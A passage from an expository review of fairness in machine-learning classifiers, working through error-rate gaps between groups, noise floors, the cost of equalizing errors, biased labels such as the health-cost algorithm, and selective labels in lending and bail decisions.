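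overall error = s × E_B + (1 − s) × E_A = (s + (1 − s) × r) × E_B

≥ (s + (1 − s) × r) × E_B*, because E_B cannot be lower than E_B*.

The factor in brackets is at least r when r is at most 1, and at least (1 − s) × r otherwise, which gives the theorem. The second line alone gives a simpler and tighter limit. Suppose noise sets an error floor of 0.20 in group B and 0.10 in group A, and B makes up 20% of the population. The optimal classifier then has a ratio of 0.5 and an overall error of 0.12. The second line gives a limit of exactly 0.12, while the theorem gives 0.10. When the two groups have equal errors, both give 0.20.

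The theorem's conflict between accuracy and equal errors arises when the groups' error floors differ, as in Proposition 1 of the 2018 paper. If both groups had a floor of 0.20, the optimal classifier would already have equal errors, so equalizing them would not reduce accuracy. Than's summary of the theorem, "any decision rule is either bad or unfair", is therefore too strong.

The third theorem has the same formula and proof, except that E_B* is now the lowest error on group B within the developer's chosen class of models. A richer class can lower E_B* even when no new variable is available. However, the theorem does not cover every gap that a model class can cause. If the example with slopes of 1 and 3 had no noise, a straight line fitted to group B alone would be perfect, so E_B* would be zero and the theorem would not apply. The best line shared by both groups would still leave a gap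 of 2.40.

### What the theorem about limited samples proves

Than's second theorem concerns populations without noise, for which a perfect classifier exists. To avoid dividing by zero, Than redefines the ratio as E_A / max(E_B, c), where c is a positive constant no greater than 1. The theorem is that for any learning method and any number of records n, some such population has an expected ratio of at least 1/4.

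To construct such a population, Than gives everyone in group B the same outcome and divides group A into at least 2n equally common types. A coin toss decides the outcome for each type. The n records cover at most half of the types, and for the others any prediction is as likely to be wrong as right. Group A's expected error is therefore at least 1/4. Since the denominator of the ratio is at most 1, the expected ratio is also at least 1/4.

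This is a worst case, so the theorem does not show that real gaps will persist as data accumulate. In Than's population, the outcome for one type of person gives no information about any other type, whereas in most real data similar people tend to have similar outcomes. The population also depends on n, so a developer who doubled the number of records would have a new population with twice as many types. In any fixed population of this kind, the error would fall towards zero as the records covered more of the types.

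The minimum of 1/4 also does not rule out equal errors, since equal errors above c give a ratio of 1. A large disparity appears only if the method does well on group B. When E_B is close to zero, the expected ratio is at least about 1/(4c), which is 25 for c = 0.01.

Than's proof does not establish the further conclusion that strict control of the ratio can require exponentially many records. In the construction, the overall error is at least (1 − s)/4 for every n, whatever the value of c, so no number of records would guarantee a low error for every population. That difficulty comes from allowing any population, and would exist even if the developer had no interest in fairness.

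### When the ratio and the difference disagree

The ratio of two groups' errors can stay large, or even grow, while the difference between them shrinks to zero. In Than's example, one group's error falls as 1/n and the other's as 1/n². With 100 records, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0001, a difference of about 0.01 and a ratio of 100. With 10,000 records, the difference is about 0.0001, but the ratio is 10,000. In the earlier example of two groups that supply 10% and 90% of the data, the minority's excess error stays three times the majority's as the gap closes. The ratio of their total errors settles at the ratio of the floors, if the floors are above zero.

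Than prefers ratios because the same difference can mean different things. A difference of 0.01 is slight when the error rates are 0.51 and 0.50, but when they are 0.02 and 0.01, one group faces twice the risk. But a ratio depends on whether the developer counts errors or correct predictions. Error rates of 0.02 and 0.01 have a ratio of 2, while the corresponding accuracies, 0.98 and 0.99, have a ratio of almost 1. The difference is 0.01 either way, which means ten more wrong predictions per thousand people in one group than in the other.

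### What equal errors can cost

Suppose a model has reached floors of 0.20 in group B and 0.10 in group A, both due entirely to noise, and nobody can record anything new. Group B's error cannot fall. To make the overall errors equal, the developer has to raise group A's error to 0.20, for example by flipping a share q of its predictions at random. Flipping makes a correct prediction wrong and a wrong one correct, so group A's error becomes

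0.10 × (1 − q) + 0.90 × q = 0.10 + 0.80 × q.

This equals 0.20 when q is 0.125. Among 1,000 people in group A, the developer would flip 125 predictions. On average, 112.5 correct predictions would become wrong and 12.5 wrong ones would become correct, so total errors would rise from 100 to 200. Predictions for group B would not improve. A more careful method could choose which members of group A to misclassify, but it would still have to add 100 errors.

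Chen and colleagues consider such random changes ethically unjustifiable in medicine. If the model predicted which patients were likely to die, the changes would reverse its prediction for one in eight patients in group A, and doctors would not know which ones. Chen and colleagues argue that developers can often achieve fairness by investing in data and better models instead of giving up accuracy, and that the benefits are often worth the expense when the stakes are high.

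Methods that do not flip predictions can also make both groups worse off. Tan, Hu and Zhang tested one called GapReg, which penalizes differences between groups during training, on seven image datasets. In predicting whether celebrities had wavy hair, it narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women from 6.8 to 5.9 points by lowering accuracy for both, from 83.8% to 83.2% for the worse-served sex and from 90.5% to 89.1% for the other. Its score on equalized odds improved from 82 to 94 out of 100. On the test images, both groups did worse than under ordinary training on five of the seven datasets, and there was no dataset on which both did better.

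Most of the other fairness methods in the benchmark did not clearly outperform ordinary training with well-chosen settings. The most reliable improvement came from RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and has no fairness constraint. It improved overall performance on all seven datasets and did not reduce performance for the worse-served group on any of them, but it slightly widened the gap on five because the better-served group gained more. Tan, Hu and Zhang count this as a success because their standard, "fairness without harm", requires only that no group do worse than under ordinary training.

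A constraint can help the worse-off group when the gap arises because both groups share a model that compromises between them. In the example with slopes of 1 and 3, requiring equal errors would move the shared slope from 1.4 to 2. Group B's squared error would fall from 2.56 to 1, but group A's would rise from 0.16 to 1 and the average from 0.64 to 1. Separate slopes would be better for both groups where the law allows them, but lawyers commonly think US lending law does not.

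### How close existing methods come to the limit

A developer who wants to impose a constraint needs to know how much accuracy a classifier must lose to meet it. Wang and colleagues provide this by estimating a limit, the best possible accuracy for a given gap. They call the discrimination that comes from the data aleatoric discrimination, and a classifier's shortfall from the limit epistemic discrimination. In the terms of the 2018 decomposition, the aleatoric part reflects noise, and the epistemic part reflects bias and variance.

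Checking every classifier would be impossible, so Wang and colleagues search over tables of results instead. For each group and each true outcome, a table gives the probability of each prediction. With two groups and two outcomes, it has only eight entries, and the developer can calculate both the accuracy and the gaps from them. But no real classifier could produce most of these tables. For example, if the features contained no information about group or outcome, a classifier would have to make positive predictions at the same rate for everyone.

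A theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953 shows which tables are achievable. Suppose that each combination of group, outcome and prediction earns some number of points. A table is achievable if and only if, for every way of awarding points, it earns no more than the best possible use of the features would. If each correct prediction earns one point and each wrong one earns none, for example, the table can be no more accurate than the optimal classifier.

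There are infinitely many rules, so the algorithm adds them one at a time:

1. Find the most accurate table that meets the fairness limit and all the rules added so far.
2. Search for the rule that this table breaks by the largest margin.
3. Add that rule and repeat.

Each round excludes some impossible tables, so the estimated limit falls towards the true one. Existing fairness methods give a lower bound, because any accuracy they reach is achievable. The true limit lies between the two estimates, so it is known closely where they nearly meet. After one round, before the algorithm had added any of Blackwell's rules, the estimated limit was close to 100% accuracy however strict the fairness requirement was.

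Wang and colleagues applied this to the Adult and COMPAS data, a German credit dataset and a survey of American high-school students, measuring fairness by equalized odds. The best existing methods came close to the limit on all four datasets. These methods include Reduction, which imposes the fairness constraint during training, and FairProjection, which adjusts a trained model. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is little to gain from inventing further methods for these datasets.

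The experiments avoided the problem of small samples because the researchers treated the dataset as the entire population, training each model on all of it and drawing the test cases from the same records. A developer with a limited sample would normally fall further short of the limit. The limit applies only to the features in use. The experiments on the Adult data used six, with ages and working hours grouped into bands, so adding more of the census variables might raise the limit.

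Wang and colleagues deleted values at random to see how missing data affect the limit. They deleted each feature with a probability of 10% for men in the Adult data and white defendants in the COMPAS data, and with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 70% for women and black defendants. They then filled each blank with that feature's most common value. The limit fell as more values went missing from one group, because outcomes became harder to predict for that group and the constraint required the model to perform similarly on the other. The accuracy of Reduction also fell.

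Part of this loss may have come from how the researchers filled the blanks. Once a missing age is replaced with the most common age, a model cannot distinguish it from a real one. A model that also received a marker for each missing value would have at least as much information, so the best accuracy it could reach would be no lower. The best remedy would be to record the missing values in the first place, and no fairness constraint can substitute for that.

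### When a constraint may be justified

Sometimes the developer cannot obtain better data. Nobody knows which variables would close half of the gap in credit scores, and people who need a loan this year cannot wait for researchers to find them. A constraint might then be the only remedy available, but whether it helps depends on the measure. If the gap came from noise, equalizing overall error would not improve the prediction for any minority applicant. Lowering the threshold for minority applicants would lead lenders to approve more people who would repay, but also more who would default. There is some room to help, because in Blattner and Nelson's model, lenders who knew each applicant's true risk would have approved 9.7% of rejected minority applicants, compared with 3.2% of rejected non-minority applicants.

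The law may also require a kind of equality that accuracy cannot provide. Under the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, an employer should select people from one group at no less than 80% of the rate for another. Suppose that 30% of the men and 10% of the women who apply meet the employer's definition of a suitable candidate. A perfect classifier would select exactly those people, so the women's selection rate would be only 33% of the men's. More data or a better model would not bring the employer closer to 80%, though a different definition of suitability might.

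A constraint can also involve little loss of accuracy when the model is far from optimal. Suppose the error floors are 0.20 for group B and 0.10 for group A, and the current model has errors of 0.28 for group B and 0.20 for group A. A model with an error of 0.20 in both groups would then be possible, and it would help group B without harming group A. Wang and colleagues found that the best existing methods still came close to the limit when they started from an ordinary random forest that might not have been optimal. Chen and colleagues would prefer the developer to improve the model first, since a model at both floors would lower group A's error to 0.10 and keep group B's at 0.20. But a developer who does not know how to build that model can still use a constraint to reduce group B's errors.

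## Does a gap in error rates show unfair treatment?

A developer who collects data, changes the model or adds a constraint to narrow an error gap normally assumes that the gap is unfair. Chen and colleagues assumed this too, and also that the labels are correct. Either assumption can be wrong. A classifier can apply the same standard to everyone and still have a large gap, and it can treat a group badly even when there is no measured gap.

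### A gap without unequal treatment

Suppose that in both group A and group B, a test is positive for 80% of people whose true outcome is positive and for 20% of people whose true outcome is negative. The true outcome is positive for half of group A but only a tenth of group B. The classifier's inputs are each person's group and test result.

In group A, someone with a positive test has an 80% chance of a positive outcome (0.40 / 0.50), and someone with a negative test has a 20% chance. In group B, the chances are 31% (0.08 / 0.26) and 3% (0.02 / 0.74). The optimal prediction is whichever outcome is more likely, so the classifier follows the test in group A and predicts negative for everyone in group B.

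| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| False negative rate | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The classifier misses every positive in group B, even though the test is equally informative in both groups and everyone is predicted positive only if their chance is above 50%. Bias and variance are both zero, so under the 2018 decomposition, every gap in the table is due to noise, and more records would not change any of them. The Adult data show a milder version of this pattern. The random forest missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, but its overall error rate was lower for women.

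The gap depends on the 50% cut-off, which is the best choice only if missing a positive is as bad as a false alarm. If the test were for a treatable disease, a miss might be three times as bad, and the best cut-off would then be 25%. The classifier would follow the test in both groups, and the false positive and false negative rates would both be 0.20 in each group. Among 1,000 members of group B, it would find 80 of the 100 positives instead of none, but it would also raise 180 false alarms. Group B's overall error rate would double to 0.20, but the classifier would be more useful to its members.

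The right measure therefore depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, while calibration may matter most for a score that a doctor reads.

### Why error rates follow the distribution of risk

When a score has more than two possible values, a single cut-off will usually leave some gap in error rates between groups, wherever it is set. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that we should expect accurate predictions to produce such gaps. A person's risk is the chance of a positive outcome given the recorded features. The cut-off and the distribution of risk in a group together determine both of the group's error rates. A group's average risk equals its base rate, so if the base rates differ, the distributions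 differ too, whatever features the developer records.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Decisions about people close to the cut-off show whether a decision-maker applies the same standard to two groups. An error rate averages over everyone, including people whose risk is far from the cut-off.

Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with defendants in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Their model ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. With a risk cut-off of 25% for detention, black defendants still had a much higher false positive rate. The researchers then deliberately made the scores of black defendants less informative by pooling low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The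 false positive rates became equal only when the AUROC for black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance.

This is a problem for Hardt and colleagues' argument that requiring equal error rates gives developers a reason to collect better information about the group with more errors. For false positives, the requirement can instead discourage them from collecting it. In the invented example with a cut-off of 25%, a classifier without the test uses only the base rates, so it predicts negative for everyone in group B and has no false positives there. Adding the test raises the group's false positive rate to 0.20, although it cuts the false negative rate from 1 to 0.20. Overall error is a safer measure here because new information can never raise it when predictions are optimal.

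A group's false positive rate can improve while the group's situation gets worse. Suppose 1,000 black defendants would not reoffend if released, and the court detains 300 of them. Police then start arresting people for minor drug offences and bring in another 500 black defendants who would not reoffend. The court releases all 500. The false positive rate falls from 30% to 20%, although the court still detains 300 people who would not reoffend and police have arrested 500 more.

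Forcing the rates to be equal has drawbacks too. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that, if 25% is the best cut-off for society, equal false positive rates would require cut-offs of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (They print the two numbers the other way round, but their discussion makes sense only in this order.) White defendants would then face too strict a standard and, if most violent crime takes place within communities, black communities would suffer more crime. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) reports experiments in which the more weight a training method put on a group constraint, the less consistently the classifier treated people of similar risk alike. It also warns that people's true risk may be unknown.

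### Replies to the argument from risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single cut-off is fair only if a mistake does about the same harm whoever suffers it. Detaining a single parent may do more harm than detaining someone without children, and detaining black defendants may harm society more than detaining white ones. They would rather have policymakers openly set different cut-offs for reasons like these than derive them from a formula that equalizes error rates.

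A single cut-off also does not guarantee fair decisions, because a decision-maker can discriminate by leaving out information. Suppose a bank scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their incomes and credit histories. If black and white residents of the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can apply one cut-off to all applicants. It will still turn down creditworthy black applicants who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole districts.

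In the 2018 decomposition, the errors in this example could all be noise, since the bank's predictions may be the best possible from neighbourhood alone. So a developer may still be unfair even when noise causes the gap. Whether they are depends on why the features are so uninformative about one group, and whether the developer could have recorded better ones.

Leaving out group membership can have a similar effect. Women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who applied one cut-off to these scores would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Here the gap arises because the model cannot represent the difference between the groups, and the remedy is to include sex as an input. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason.

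*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) raises a different objection, that reducing false positives need not increase false negatives. This is right as long as part of the error is bias or variance, which a better model can reduce. Once only noise is left, moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

The deepest disagreement is about base rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel grant that past social and economic discrimination has helped to produce the difference in reoffending, but they consider it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for measuring that difference accurately. One can accept this and still object to what a court or lender does with the prediction. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* concludes that when a population contains real disparities, equal performance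 is an unreliable measure of fairness, even if the data represent that population well. It recommends that evaluators state their assumptions about what causes the groups to differ. For instance, if a factory's pollution made a disease more common in one neighbourhood, that could explain an error gap in a good diagnostic test, and the remedy would be to address the pollution.

### Unfairness without a gap

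*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that no finite checklist of measures can prove two groups to be alike. Its basic theorem covers criteria that compare the average of some quantity across two groups. Whenever the groups' features are distributed differently, some further criterion will detect a difference, however many the groups have already passed. For example, two groups might have the same average income but a different spread of incomes. The paper draws a stronger conclusion, which the theorem does not establish, because groups can differ in ways that have nothing to do with unfair treatment.

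A more practical problem is that every error rate relies on the recorded outcome. Suppose a company wants to predict which workers are qualified for promotion, and its records show exactly who has the necessary skills. Supervisors label every worker correctly, except that they mark each qualified member of group B as unqualified with probability q. The classifier knows each worker's group and has unlimited data, so it predicts whichever label is more common among similar workers.

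| q | Prediction for qualified members of B | Measured error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | qualified | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | qualified | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | unqualified | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | unqualified | 0 | 1 |

Both errors are shares of group B's qualified members. When q is 0.3, the classifier is right about all of them, and the measured error comes entirely from the supervisors' mistakes. When q is 0.6, the classifier is wrong about all of them, but the measured error is only slightly higher. When every supervisor is prejudiced against group B, the classifier learns the record perfectly, so the measured error is zero, the same as for group A, and no gap appears. In the experiment by Claucich and colleagues, extra records could average out the wrong labels because fewer than half of the labels were wrong.

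The decomposition attributes all the measured error in this table to noise. Recording more variables, the usual remedy for noise, could do harm here. Suppose q is 0.3 because three in ten supervisors mark every qualified member of group B as unqualified, while the others label everyone correctly. If the company records which supervisor rated each worker, the classifier can predict the prejudiced ratings. The measured error then falls from 0.3 to 0, but the true error rises from 0 to 0.3.

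Equalizing error rates could also backfire. If group B has 1,000 members, half of them qualified, and q is 0.3, the supervisors mark 650 as unqualified. The classifier correctly predicts that 150 of those 650 are qualified, but they count as false positives, so the measured false positive rate is 23%, compared with zero in group A. A company that wanted to equalize the two rates might make the classifier stricter with group B.

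*An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of the last row. It measures discrimination as the difference between two groups' shares of favourable outcomes. By this measure, a model that makes no errors reproduces whatever discrimination its training data contain. In the paper's example, one in six women and six in eight men have the favourable outcome, and an error-free classifier predicts those same shares.

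Corbett-Davies and Goel consider bias in the labels perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair prediction. Errors in the features are easier to handle. For example, if police arrest black drug sellers more often than white ones, the same arrest record can indicate different behavior in the two groups. A model that includes race as a feature can learn to weight arrests differently for each group, as long as the outcome it predicts is recorded accurately. If the outcome is recorded wrongly, the model can't be corrected this way, because the developer has nothing else to check the predictions against.

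Outside evidence has to fill that gap. To estimate q, the company could ask a second panel to assess a random sample of workers without telling it their group or their supervisor's rating. In criminal justice, Skeem and Lowenkamp compared the race of people arrested for violent crime with the race of offenders as victims described them, and found that the two were consistent. Arrests for drug offences are a much worse label, since studies suggest that police are substantially more likely to arrest minority offenders than white ones. Lenders have a better label, because a missed payment is the event they want to predict.

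### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-documented case of a misleading label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. They use commercial algorithms to decide which patients to consider, and by industry estimates such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one of the most widely used of these algorithms, along with its predictions for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

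The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's medical costs the following year. It does not use race as a feature. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black and White patients with the same score had similar later costs. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and other clinical measurements at the same score. These measurements matter because a count of diagnoses could be too low for people who see doctors less often.

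This happened because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poverty can still make it harder to reach a doctor or take time off work, and Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence of discrimination by doctors and distrust among patients. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs.

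To estimate the effect, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real system would probably raise the share by less, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm would know in advance. To get a better idea of how much a real system could achieve, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label.

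| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Doctors' judgement had made much less difference. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

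The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The company and the researchers then replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, keeping the same patients, features and training method. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

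Chen and colleagues' method would not have found this problem, because it would have analysed errors in predicting cost. More patients or a more flexible model would not have helped either. Once someone has chosen a better label, the developer can use the method to examine whether errors in predicting illness differ by group, and why.

Choosing that label usually requires someone who knows the field, but data can help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which uses small samples to compare how easily a model can learn each candidate label for each group. Its developers tested it on the three labels in the table with only 1,024 patients, balanced by race, and report that it can identify the least biased one. It can only compare labels that someone has already collected, so it would not help a company whose records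 contained only cost.

### Outcomes known only for accepted people

Sometimes the labels are accurate but cover only part of the population. Researchers call these selective labels. A lender finds out who repays only among the people it gives loans to, and a court finds out who reoffends only among the defendants it releases. In the following invented example, a lender considers 1,000 applicants from each group.

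| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 500 |
| Accepted | 500 | 200 |
| – of whom repay | 450 | 180 |
| Error among accepted applicants | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Error among all applicants | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| False negative rate among accepted applicants | 0 | 0 |
| False negative rate among all applicants | 0.10 | 0.64 |

The lender turns away 320 members of group B who would have repaid, but its records show no gap because one in ten borrowers defaults in each group. The false negative rate is even less informative, because the lender can only observe repayment among people it accepted. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the measured gap in this rate is always zero when a decision-maker evaluates its own decisions using only the people it accepted.

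A lender can try to fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this distorts a group's overall error by the share of the group that the lender rejected, multiplied by the average mistake in the predictions for those people. In the example, 40% of group B's rejected applicants would have repaid. If the lender predicts 20%, it understates group B's error by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, giving 0.18 instead of 0.34. If its predictions for group A are right, the gap appears to be 0.08 instead of 0.24. The lender needs better predictions for the group it rejects more often, but it has learned less about that group.

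Valdrighi and colleagues tested the consequences in a simulated lending market, using the gap in false negative rates. Three methods designed to keep such gaps small, but given only the outcomes of accepted people, left true gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, compared with 0.38 for a method that ignored fairness. Their own method, which fills in missing outcomes and accepts some riskier applicants to learn about them, reduced the gap to 0.03 but earned about 23% less than the method that ignored fairness. The improvement was smaller in a simulation of school admissions, where the gap was 0.12 under their method and 0.14 to 0.18 under the others.

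Their calculation requires overlap, which means that every kind of applicant the lender rejects must have had some chance of acceptance. If the lender accepts one in ten applicants of a certain kind at random, each one accepted can represent nine similar applicants it rejected. If it always rejects that kind, no weighting of the data can recover the missing outcomes.

If a lender assumes nothing about the applicants it rejected, its records do not show which group has the higher error. In the example, anywhere from none to all of the rejected applicants might have repaid, so group A's error could be anything from 0.05 to 0.55, and group B's anything from 0.02 to 0.82. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in acceptance rates, which the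 lender can observe for everyone. They show that the data can sometimes prove that a particular alternative to the lender's current rule would be more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

For example, suppose the lender accepted 90 of 100 similar applicants and 60 of those 90 defaulted. Even if the ten rejected applicants would all have repaid, most of the 100 would default, so rejecting all 100 would mean fewer mistakes. The lender would still have to check how this changed the difference in acceptance rates. Such comparisons matter in American employment law, where a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect.

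Liu, Molinari and Velez can estimate the whole range of best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness if they make a stronger assumption, that people whose outcomes are missing do not differ systematically from others with the same recorded features. This assumption fails if a loan officer's decision depends on something in an interview that is never recorded. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* reaches a similar conclusion for selection in general. Without explicit assumptions about how people entered the data, comparisons of performance between groups and the usual statistical alternatives may both be invalid.

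A developer can still estimate the variance in the 2018 decomposition for rejected applicants by measuring how much models trained on different samples disagree about them, because this requires only their features. Large disagreement suggests that the models were trained on too few similar people. Noise and bias depend on outcomes, so estimates from accepted applicants may not hold for rejected ones.

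Lenders and courts can obtain some of the missing outcomes from other sources. Blattner and Nelson used defaults on other debts for people whom mortgage lenders had rejected. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest using the randomness in human decisions. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The stricter judge releases 600, of whom 60 reoffend, and the more lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 reoffend. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the 300 additional defendants include 120 reoffenders, a rate of 40%. Repeating the calculation for each group would show whether the strict judge applies the same standard to both, but it would not cover the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge detains.
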